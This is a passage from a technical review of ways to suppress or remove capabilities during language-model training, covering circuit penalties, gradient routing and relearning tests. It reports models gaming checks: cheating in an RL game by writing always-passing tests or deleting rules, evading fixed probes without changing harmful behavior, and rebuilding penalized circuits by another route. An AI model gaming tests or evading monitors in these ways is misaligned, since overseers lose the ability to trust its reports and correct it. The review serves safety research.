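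It is also unclear how often early training prevents later learning. In biology, a critical period is a window after which an animal or person can no longer easily learn something. Chen and colleagues use the term for the time before the alternative strategy takes hold. But they also note that after brief suppression, the models learned the structure as soon as the penalty allowed it, which doesn't fit the biological definition.

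Studies of other models disagree. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) found that a speech model did not become worse at distinguishing the sounds of a second language when training on that language began later. According to the same paper, text models also show no critical period unless researchers deliberately reduce their ability to change. *Lost but not erased* (2026), by contrast, found that early exposure to a language had lasting effects on speech models whose ability to change stayed constant. Its explanation is that early structure becomes fixed because later learning builds on it. If that is right, penalizing an established circuit would do more damage than penalizing one that nothing else depends on yet.

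The effects of early training can also last without preventing later learning. In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), researchers took 1.2 billion tokens that help a circuit form and put them at the start of a run, keeping the overall set of training text the same. After 100 billion tokens, the model still predicted mathematics and code better than one trained on the same text in mixed order, but it was no better on web text.

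### Penalizing induction heads in GPT-2

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied the same kind of penalty to the induction circuit. They trained two-layer GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens and penalized attention from each token to the token that followed its previous occurrence. They could not tell which repetitions in ordinary text help induction heads form, so they computed the penalty on separate random sequences of 50 to 512 tokens, each repeated until it filled the model's context.

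In a normal model, the highest prefix-matching score of any head jumped at about 64 million tokens. With λ at either 0.001 or 0.01, this score stayed near zero throughout training. The penalized models also gained less from earlier context, as measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Around the time induction heads normally form, this measure briefly fell below zero, meaning the models predicted late tokens worse than early ones.

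Aoyama and Wilcox also repeated the grammar experiment, with similar results. Under the weaker penalty, grammatical attention rose briefly and then fell to almost nothing. The stronger penalty prevented nearly all of it. Grammar scores were lowest under the stronger penalty. So BERT, which reads text in both directions, isn't the only model whose grammar depends on this kind of attention.

The study aimed to explain why a language model's predictions match human reading times less and less well after an early point in training. Penalizing grammatical attention generally improved the match at the end of training, while penalizing induction heads had mixed effects. In many cases, the match still declined somewhat. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that their penalties may not have suppressed the whole transition, so other abilities that normally follow it, such as memorization, could have developed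 anyway.

### Copying by another route

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried a similar penalty and found that it did not stop models from copying. They added the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the loss:

L = L_text + λ · (1/N) Σ (prefix-matching score of each head)

where N is the number of heads. When they computed the scores on random repeated sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept using it on ordinary text. This casts some doubt on the near-zero scores that Aoyama and Wilcox reported, because they also used random sequences for both the penalty and the test. The smaller benefit from earlier context suggests that their penalty affected ordinary text too, but it doesn't show that copying had stopped.

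Şahin and colleagues then computed the penalty on the training text itself. Prefix-matching scores fell on both kinds of text, yet the model could still copy random sequences. Take the sequence

A B C D A B ?

In a sequence such as B C D … B, an induction head at the second B normally attends to C. The penalized model instead attended to D, one position later, and still predicted C. Presumably a previous-token head had already copied information about C into D's position. The penalty did not cover attention to D, so the model could keep the ability while its score stayed low.

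A made-up example shows why a stronger penalty would not help. Suppose training can reach three solutions, and λ is 0.1:

| Solution | Text loss | Circuit score | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction circuit | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| Copying from the next position | 2.01 | 0 | 2.01 |
| No copying | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The alternative route has the lowest total. Raising λ increases the ordinary circuit's total but does not change the other two, so it never pushes training to give up copying. Removing the ability to copy requires either penalizing every route or making copying useless for prediction.

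Şahin and colleagues also tried destroying the heads directly by resetting a head's weights to random values whenever its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. In a model with 160 million weights, about three times as many heads later scored above 0.25 as in normal training. When they also reset the optimizer's state for the reset heads, training stalled and the scores of all heads rose. The model kept rebuilding the circuit because copying still helped it predict the training text.

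Removing the reward for copying worked much better. In a model with a billion weights, the researchers masked the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7 percent of all tokens. By the end of training, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than in the normal model. The choice of tokens mattered more than the number. At step 5,000, accuracy was 93.7 percent in the normal model, 93.5 percent in a model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens masked, and 13.3 percent in the model with the copyable tokens masked. The researchers applied the mask from the start of training, as Wang and Murfet did with their reweighting.

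### Whether blocking the circuit blocks the capability

Penalizing a circuit makes sense only if the capability depends on it, and some experiments support this assumption. When researchers suppressed grammatical attention in BERT and GPT-2, both models got worse at grammar. Baherwani and colleagues instead pushed a model's attention toward the pattern required by small artificial tasks. On one task, the assisted model learned in fewer than 1,000 steps, while an ordinary model had made almost no progress after 10,000. Finding the right attention pattern was evidently the slow part, so blocking that pattern should at least delay the ability.

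But a circuit may matter less than the timing of its formation suggests. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, even in tasks without literal copying. Şahin and colleagues tested this with their masked model on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing examples for Greece and China. The masked model averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the normal model. Some tasks had so few possible answers that the right one often appeared among the examples. When the researchers excluded such examples, the masked model did better than the normal one, at 22.1 percent compared with 15.1. Both models began to improve on these tasks at about the same time, and models with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

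These scores are low, and the masked model retained some copying ability, so the experiment doesn't prove that induction heads contribute nothing to the tasks. But it does show that a developer could suppress most copying and leave the broader ability intact. The masked model was also worse at ordinary prediction, with a loss on held-out text of 3.76 at step 5,000, compared with 2.67 for the normal model.

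Redundancy is another reason a capability can survive. Singh and colleagues trained two-layer models to match an image with an earlier one and copy its label. Several induction heads formed in the second layer. Disabling the strongest head after training lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the weaker heads together could do its job. The researchers then trained new models with all but one of the second-layer heads disabled from the start. The models learned the task almost perfectly whichever head was left active, but they learned it later in training.

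Other models have backups that become active only after a failure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied the circuit that chooses the right name to complete sentences such as "Tom handed the menu to". After the researchers removed the main heads, a group of backup heads took over much of their function, so the model's behavior changed far less than its internal activity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that could do the same job in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

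Some circuits have no obvious backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit that each of four models used to distinguish living things from objects, then searched the rest of the model and found no compact replacement. They caution that the ability could still be spread over a larger set of connections, or that a different search might find a backup.

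These studies removed components from finished models, whereas a model penalized during training has the rest of training to adapt. A developer can deal with duplicate heads by penalizing the pattern wherever it occurs, as Chen and colleagues did when they based their penalty on the strongest attention across all heads. A model could still learn a different computation with the same result, as happened with copying from the next position.

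Training can also help where removing parts of a finished model fails. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model still showed an unwanted behavior 88 percent of the time after the researcher switched off four associated features. Fine-tuning the model with the identified features held at zero reduced the rate to 0 percent, with a modest loss of coding ability. The researcher's explanation is that redundant pathways can compensate for switched-off features, but fine-tuning can change those pathways.

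### Slowing attention down

A cruder option is to slow learning in whole layers. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the learning rate of the query and key weights, which control attention, to a quarter of its normal value in the upper half of a model. They ended the slowdown once heads in the lower layers began attending to earlier occurrences of the same token, between 3 and 12 percent of the way through the run.

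In a 270-million-weight model, upper-layer attention became sharply focused 20 percent of the way through training instead of 3 percent. The lower layers developed on schedule. The slowed model reached the normal model's final loss with 13 percent fewer tokens and depended less on upper-layer attention. Disabling the upper layers' queries and keys at the end of training raised its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 17, compared with 146 in the normal model. The method also improved a 700-million-weight model, but by less.

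Developers can use this method without knowing anything about the circuit, and it can improve the model. But it delays useful specialization as well as unwanted specialization, and the upper layers still specialize eventually. Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve training and did not test whether the delay prevented any particular capability. The benefit also depends on the architecture. Models such as LLaMA use gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together. In a LLaMA-style model of the same size, upper-layer attention was already less sharp early in training, and slowing its specialization made almost no difference to the final loss.

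### Training against a detector

The copying workaround is an example of a general problem. Training against a detector rewards a model for anything that lowers the detector's score. If the model can lower the score without losing a useful capability, the detector can stop registering that capability, and researchers can then no longer rely on it as a warning.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this during fine-tuning. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, in this case to recognize harmful or dishonest answers. The researchers fine-tuned models to keep the probe's score z below −1, using the loss

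L_probe = average of max(0, 1 + z)

plus a second term that kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original. When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Their average harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had moved to the side of the probe's boundary that counted as harmless, without a matching change in behavior.

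Updating the probe after every training step gave much better results. Harmful compliance fell substantially, and in a separate experiment the honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. New probes trained on the finished models could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before. In this setting, training against a detector did not make these properties undetectable, as long as the detector was updated along with the model.

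After training against harmfulness probes, the models often avoided giving harmful answers by producing broken text or changing the subject, instead of refusing as intended. They explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat the probes, so a determined user might still recover the harmful behavior.

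The results of training against a probe also depend on the training method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) added a probe penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on toxic data. Toxicity rose slightly less than it would have without the penalty, and the model partly evaded the probe. Toxicity remained much easier to detect when probe scores were instead used to choose which of two answers the model should prefer. Even then, the researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped representing toxic ideas or had only stopped expressing them.

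A small experiment in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that a mechanism can remain after training changes the model's behavior. The researchers trained models with 3.4 million weights to retrieve labels from examples in the prompt, then penalized retrieval on prompts in which every label was unique. Four of the five models learned the task, and all four developed a gate that controlled the retrieval mechanism. Models trained without the penalty developed no gate. The penalty taught the models when not to use the mechanism, so a test on only the penalized prompts could have wrongly suggested that the mechanism was gone.

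Continuously updated probes would be harder to use in pretraining. The developer would need labeled examples of the unwanted capability and a model that already showed enough of it for a probe to detect. Early in a run, a model may not represent the difference between a harmful answer and a harmless one. The probe experiments also started from finished models and trained them relatively little. A pretraining run would cover trillions of tokens, giving the model much more opportunity to learn a way around the penalty.

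## Confining the capability to removable parameters

A penalty on a circuit conflicts with the ordinary training loss, so when copying lowers that loss, the model tends to learn another way to copy. A developer can avoid this conflict by letting the capability form in a designated part of the network and then deleting that part. The loss stays the same, so it doesn't reward moving the capability elsewhere. The main technique is gradient routing, which controls which weights each piece of text can update.

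### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, removed capabilities from language models in three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons, with random initial weights, to chosen layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the text. On tokens from the unwanted subject, the new neurons learn normally, while the original neurons in those layers learn more slowly, not at all, or in the opposite direction.
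3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

Routing leaves the model's predictions unchanged and affects only how errors flow back through the network. If a is a neuron's output and m is a number the developer chooses for each token, the software replaces a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The total always equals a. With m = 1 the gradient passes normally, and with m = 0 nothing flows back through that neuron.

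The first test used a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories. Cloud and colleagues treated every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland as unwanted, about a fifth of the data. When all of these stories were labelled, filtering them out before training produced the model that was hardest to retrain. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted capability than filtering did, and the removal survived retraining better. However, gradient routing made the model worse at the remaining stories, especially when more text was routed.

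Routing can beat filtering because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labeled text creates useful features in the new neurons. Those features then help predict similar unlabeled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In a model with 303 million weights, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that entry came to also include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

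They also routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the designated neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). After repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The difference is real but small, and it doesn't show whether the model could still answer dangerous questions.

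### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer from the start, and treats text differently depending on its label:

| Text | During prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | Whole model active | Reserved weights only |
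| Confidently labeled as ordinary | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | Whole model active | All weights |

Setting the reserved weights to zero on some ordinary text trains the rest of the model to work without them. At the end of training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the neurons' outputs, whereas Shilov and colleagues computed all the gradients normally and then discarded the updates to weights that should not change. Suppose a reserved neuron in layer 3 affects the prediction partly through an ordinary neuron in layer 5. Blocking the gradient at the layer 5 neuron also stops the error signal from passing back through it to layer 3, so the reserved neuron learns as if that path did not exist. Discarding only the layer 5 neuron's weight updates still lets the correct signal reach the reserved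 neuron.

When gradients are blocked at a neuron's output, the weights that carry that output back into the residual stream still learn from the unwanted text, because they get their gradient from the error further along. In a comparison on Wikipedia, the older version ended with losses roughly equal to those of a model trained on filtered data when that model was 20 percent of the way through training.

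For that comparison, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens and tried to remove biology. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, so 99 percent corresponds to a 100-fold slowdown:

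| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than normal on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with more general text in place of the filtered text. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology while keeping more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. It probably did better than the weak filter because medical articles contain biology but are not labeled as biology.

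To test how well the method tolerates missing labels, the team trained smaller models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. For a model with 64 million weights, one-fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the team deleted the removable weights, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent of the unlabeled text's effect had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering removed Spanish as well as this method did only when it caught every Spanish story, but it usually left the model better at English.

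The removed biology knowledge was also slow to return. The masked model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and the model treated with RMU, the unlearning method discussed earlier, needed 50. But when Shilov and colleagues compared models that were equally good at general knowledge, the masked model relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one at first and then at the same rate, so some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

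### When the rest of the network depends on the removable part

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, are more skeptical of strict separation. They wanted to isolate a model's memorization of passages repeated in its training data. When they let repeated passages update only one set of neurons and all other text update only another, the model learned slowly and ended with a much higher loss than a normally trained one. Deleting the memorization neurons then raised the loss further, because the remaining neurons had adapted to the presence of the deleted ones. This damage grew as training went on.

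Selective gradient masking deals with this dependence by switching the reserved weights off for part of the ordinary text. Learning is still somewhat slower, which accounts for the 5 percent penalty on general knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues instead let all text update a shared set of neurons and give each repeated passage its own small extra set, active only for that passage. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, deleting the extra neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen passages, without hurting general performance. But the method relies on the shared neurons forgetting a passage between repetitions. A subject such as virology comes up in many documents that reinforce one another, so the shared neurons would probably learn it.

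### Several removable parts in one run

The largest pretraining test comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, who trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. They added a small MLP for each sensitive subject beside the main MLP in every layer:

output = main(x) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(x)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if not. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. In a model with 800 million weights, text on a sensitive subject always updated its own module and updated the shared weights half the time. During a fifth of the batches of ordinary text, one randomly chosen module was switched on, so that the main network learned to work with or without it.

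This single run closely matched five separately trained models, one trained on no sensitive subjects and four trained on one each. Modules also worked in combination, although the researchers never trained the model with all of them switched on. For both filtering and routing, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as models grew. However, the researchers trained each model of 2 billion weights or more only once, and the 5-billion-weight model's result on the retained subject did not fit the trend.

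With half of the labels missing, the routed model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, and the filtered model was as good as one 85 percent of the way through. Routing clearly worked better, but the routed model still retained much of the capability. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn from general language much of what they need to predict specialized text, which would explain why removal looks more complete at larger scales.

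### Starting partway through a run

None of these pretraining experiments began routing at a mid-run checkpoint. A developer who added removable neurons after an alarm could confine what the model learned from then on, but whatever it had learned before would stay in the shared weights. Absorption might also work less well, because unlabeled text could strengthen the features already in the shared weights instead of those in the new neurons.

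Roland and colleagues showed that a removable part can be added late if the rest of the model has never learned the subject. They trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each sensitive subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as routing from the start. A developer could therefore roll back to a checkpoint from before the capability formed, filter the remaining text, and add the capability in an adapter at the end. With half of the labels missing, the adapters no longer matched routing and removed no more than ordinary filtering did.

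The closest evidence on moving knowledge that a model already has comes from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They started from three finished mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For the 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5, the procedure was as follows:

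1. In every layer, find the eight experts that hazardous biology text uses more often than general text does. Copy them, and halve the strength of the originals.
2. Train on 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text. Extra loss terms steer hazardous tokens toward the copies and general tokens away from them. General text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off.
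3. Delete the copies, then apply a light round of RMU to the remaining experts.

The training takes little compute compared with a pretraining run of trillions of tokens, and the copies add only about 3 percent to the 256 experts in each layer. For Qwen3.5, the second step kept the copied experts' weights fixed and trained only the routing and the original experts, whose hazardous knowledge was supposed to fade from lack of use.

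Most of it did not fade. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | not reported |
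| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Same, but copies reattached for fine-tuning and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Deleting the copies removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. RMU suppressed most of the rest, but fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 63.0 percent, almost exactly the level after deletion alone. One of the other two models showed the same pattern on biology. Only the deletion, therefore, seems to have had a lasting effect.

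Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8 percent result, which applies when the developer fine-tunes the model with the copies attached. The router then sends related tokens to the copies, so removing the copies also removes the relearned knowledge. This is useful for a developer's own post-training, but someone who downloads the released model has no copies to reattach. For that case, 63.0 percent is a better guide to what ordinary fine-tuning would restore, and deliberate training on biology could restore more.

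The method also removed legitimate knowledge. After the deletion and RMU, accuracy on ten biology and health subjects in the general MMLU exam fell from 86.9 to 66.9 percent, while accuracy on all other subjects fell from 81.7 to 79.0 percent.

Confining unwanted knowledge to removable parameters might be easier in a mid-run checkpoint than in a finished model, because the checkpoint holds less of that knowledge and has more ordinary training ahead of it. Until someone tests this, it is safer to decide on routing before the run, or to roll back far enough that there is little unwanted knowledge to move.

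### Routing a disposition during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, developers can sometimes use a monitor to detect a disposition such as cheating in individual attempts, but the monitor will miss some cases. Penalizing the attempts it catches has the same weakness as training against a fixed probe, because the model can switch to forms of cheating that the monitor misses.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to decide which weights learn from an attempt, without changing the reward. They freeze a pretrained model and attach two adapters, a permanent one and a disposable one that they later delete. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the disposable adapter, while other attempts update both. They also train the model on separate tasks with only the permanent adapter active, so that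 this adapter learns to work alone.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, using an arithmetic game. The model writes both a solution and the test that checks it, so it can cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing a rule from the test or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

Without intervention, the model cheated on most attempts. A penalty stopped it from writing tests that always pass, but it then removed a rule on about 26 percent of attempts. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts during training, and almost never after the researchers deleted the disposable adapter. On a version of the game that allowed no cheating, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters learned from every attempt, the model still cheated on about 22 percent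 of attempts after the researchers deleted one, so the near-elimination of cheating depended on routing.

In the test with the 8-billion-parameter model, the kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect never became common in the routed runs, apparently because the model had already found an easier way to cheat. The test therefore does not show that routing captured them. Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In some of them, the model kept cheating in undetected ways throughout training, and deleting the removable adapter suppressed this cheating too. On two of the six tasks, however, performance fell to almost zero if the permanent adapter was never trained alone.

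In a larger test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30 percent for a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions. Each method was run only once, and most methods led to little cheating without the prompt.

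In all of these tests, routing began after pretraining. That may be the right time to target reward-seeking, which can grow during reinforcement learning, but the method would not remove a disposition already present in the frozen base model. It also fails if the model cheats on every attempt, because the permanent adapter then has no honest behavior to learn from.

### What the developer gives up

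Routing still requires labels, so someone has to decide before training what counts as the unwanted subject. It tolerates missing labels better than filtering does, but it cannot separate a dangerous ability from a useful one if both rely on the same knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, as filtered models can.

The model has the capability until the developer deletes the removable part. Some developers would want this, because they could offer the full model to vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, and the reduced model to everyone else. With Qwen3.5, for example, reattaching the copied experts before any further fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 32.4 to 80.8 percent.

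Settings that remove a capability thoroughly can also make the full model worse at it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the settings that removed biology best also kept the reserved weights from learning it well. Before deletion, the full model was only as good at biology as a normal model trained with 85 percent less compute. Looser settings reduced this compute gap to 30 percent, but the gap after deletion was only 88 percent, compared with about 95 percent for filtering.

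A developer with no vetted users gets the risk without this benefit. Anyone who stole a checkpoint during the run would get the removable part along with the rest of the model, so the developer would have to protect every saved copy and delete that part before releasing any of them.

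## Checking that the intervention worked

The loop that Barez and colleagues describe ends with re-evaluating the model. A low score after an intervention is ambiguous because the capability may never have been about to form, the model may have it without showing it, or the model may have become worse at everything. A developer needs several checks to tell these apart, and has to plan the first check before restarting the run.

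### A comparison branch

A comparison branch continues the original run from the same checkpoint without the intervention. If the capability appears there but not in the treated run, the developer has some reason to credit the intervention. If it appears in neither, the alarm may have been false.

In the earlier rollback example, the developer went back from 1.05 to 0.95 trillion tokens. The original run had already covered that stretch, so the developer can resume that run at 1.05 trillion and use it as the branch. At the speed and price assumed there, running the branch to 1.19 trillion tokens, where the capability was forecast to appear, would cost about $50,000, and running it to the latest forecast point would cost about $110,000. The developer should keep the resulting checkpoint for later tests and store it securely, because it has the unwanted capability.

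The two branches should differ only in the intervention. If the developer also raised the learning rate when restarting, the comparison branch needs the same change and has to start from 0.95 trillion tokens. When the intervention removes text, it is also useful to run another branch that removes the same amount of text at random. Şahin and colleagues used this kind of control when they masked randomly chosen tokens, which left copying almost unchanged.

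A single pair of branches can still mislead, because chance affects when a capability appears and sometimes whether it appears. Repeating the comparison with several seeds is practical only in smaller models. A short branch also can't show whether the treated run will acquire the capability later.

### Eliciting the capability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A developer can put worked examples in the prompt, try several question formats, or first train the model to answer questions in general. With a weak prompt, a model that still has an ability but no longer shows it by default looks the same as one that lacks it.

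Masking medical tokens acts directly on the loss, so Rathi and Radford also tested their models in other ways. They fine-tuned their largest models on 122,000 general examples, mostly multiple-choice questions, before giving them medical exams. The fine-tuning raised accuracy on similar unseen questions from 23 to 66 percent. They also trained the models to chat and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade their answers to common health questions. Answers from the models trained with token filtering were about a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's.

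The exams were also tried on smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones did too badly for the results to mean anything. A developer should therefore confirm that the comparison branch passes a test before concluding anything from the treated model's failure on it.

A model may also understand something it no longer produces. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model lost the ability to write French before step 100, but after that step it could still use a French passage to predict the English text that followed. Testing only whether it could write French would have missed this remaining ability.

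Loss can also overstate how much of a capability was removed. Deleting part of a network may make some words extremely improbable, which raises the loss but is easy to repair. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by fitting one adjustment per vocabulary token before measuring the loss. They also checked that the higher loss on biology was spread across many tokens instead of coming from a few extreme ones.

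### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the treated model on the unwanted capability and measures how much data it takes to restore it. After unlearning, very little data is often enough. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict chosen text worse, lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.8 to 38.9 percent. Twenty-five steps of fine-tuning then raised it to 61.0 percent.

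A fine-tuning test that stops too soon can give the wrong result. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model that showed the unwanted behavior in 2 to 3 percent of held-out cases after fine-tuning on ten examples, and in 88 percent after 25 examples.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested suppression during pretraining, again with medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents they had removed. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The table shows the results for models with about a billion weights. Both loss columns are relative to the unfiltered model, before fine-tuning:

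| Method | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU, the unlearning method, produced the highest medical loss, but undoing its effect took only about a fourteenth as much data as undoing suppression during pretraining. Medical loss before fine-tuning was therefore a poor guide to how long the effect would last. Every model eventually matched the unfiltered one, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. On medical questions, the suppressed model's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer fine-tuning run. Glarou and Jaggi used only one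 pretraining seed.

Suppression also worked when it began late. In models with 521 million weights, starting suppression 60 percent of the way through pretraining raised the required fine-tuning to 16 times that of filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when suppression ran from the start. However, the late start hurt biology performance more, and all these models trained on filtered text from the beginning.

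Token counts are hard to interpret without a control from the same experiment. The Wikipedia model that Shilov and colleagues treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens to relearn biology, far more than any model in the table above, even though it was smaller. The two teams used different text and fine-tuning procedures, so only the ratios within each study are informative.

The best control is a model that never learned the capability. *UNO* (2025) used one to test unlearning in image generators, fine-tuning each model on 20 images of a removed category. Compared with a model retrained without the category, every unlearned model regained less of it for handwritten digits but more of it for celebrity faces.

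A full-size control would take as much compute as the main run, so a developer would probably have to train a pair of smaller models instead. The checkpoint from which the run restarted already exists and could serve as a control, but it has had less general training and may learn more slowly for that reason.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Luo and colleagues trained a model on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned it on text that used only some of the rules, and then retrained it on the full grammar. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer the model took to use the missing rules again. This slowdown began while the model's internal representations of those rules were still almost intact. Apparently, retraining was slower because it first had to undo the fine-tuning's suppression of the rules. They ran the retraining test with a single seed.

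The result also depends on the choice of fine-tuning text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model could look robust when fine-tuned only on text it was meant to retain, yet recover most of the removed content once the removed text was added. It also excludes settings in which no model recovered, since an attack that never works can't show whether a model is robust. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), 50 steps of training on background text failed to bring back a secret that researchers had edited out of a model, but one step of training on the secret itself restored it.

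### What a pre-release defense has to withstand

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a finished model's scores in a forbidden subject rise when someone fine-tunes it. In one experiment, the models had learned facts about 180 fictional authors, and facts about 20 others were the forbidden subject. The defender trained the models to resist learning the forbidden facts, and an attacker then tried to teach the models those facts.

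Li and colleagues recorded how many of the forbidden answers they could extract at several points during the attack. They also recorded the attacker's highest score while the model kept at least 90 percent of its general ability, which excludes attacks that ruin the model.

The defense worked much better when the defender and the attacker used the same questions. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the extraction score after five passes through the attacker's data was 91 percent without a defense and 45 percent with one. When the attacker used different questions about the same authors, the defended model scored 93 percent, so the defense had not helped. A developer should therefore test relearning on text that was not used in the intervention.

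### Suppression, delay and prevention

Suppose a developer has treated a run and tests three models on 1,000 four-option questions about a forbidden subject. The original is the comparison branch, and the never-exposed model trained on text without the subject. The developer fine-tunes all three on the same new text. The invented scores below show three possible results for the treated model:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 1 million tokens | After 10 million | After 100 million |
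|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 66% | 67% | 69% |
| Treated: suppression | 27% | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Treated: delay | 27% | 30% | 60% | 69% |
| Treated: prevention | 27% | 28% | 36% | 58% |
| Never exposed | 26% | 28% | 35% | 58% |

Before fine-tuning, the three treated models all perform near chance and can't be told apart. If the intervention only suppressed the capability, the capability is still there and a little fine-tuning restores it. If the intervention delayed it, the model improves little at first but then learns much faster than a model that never had the capability. If the intervention prevented it, the model learns at about the same rate as the never-exposed model.

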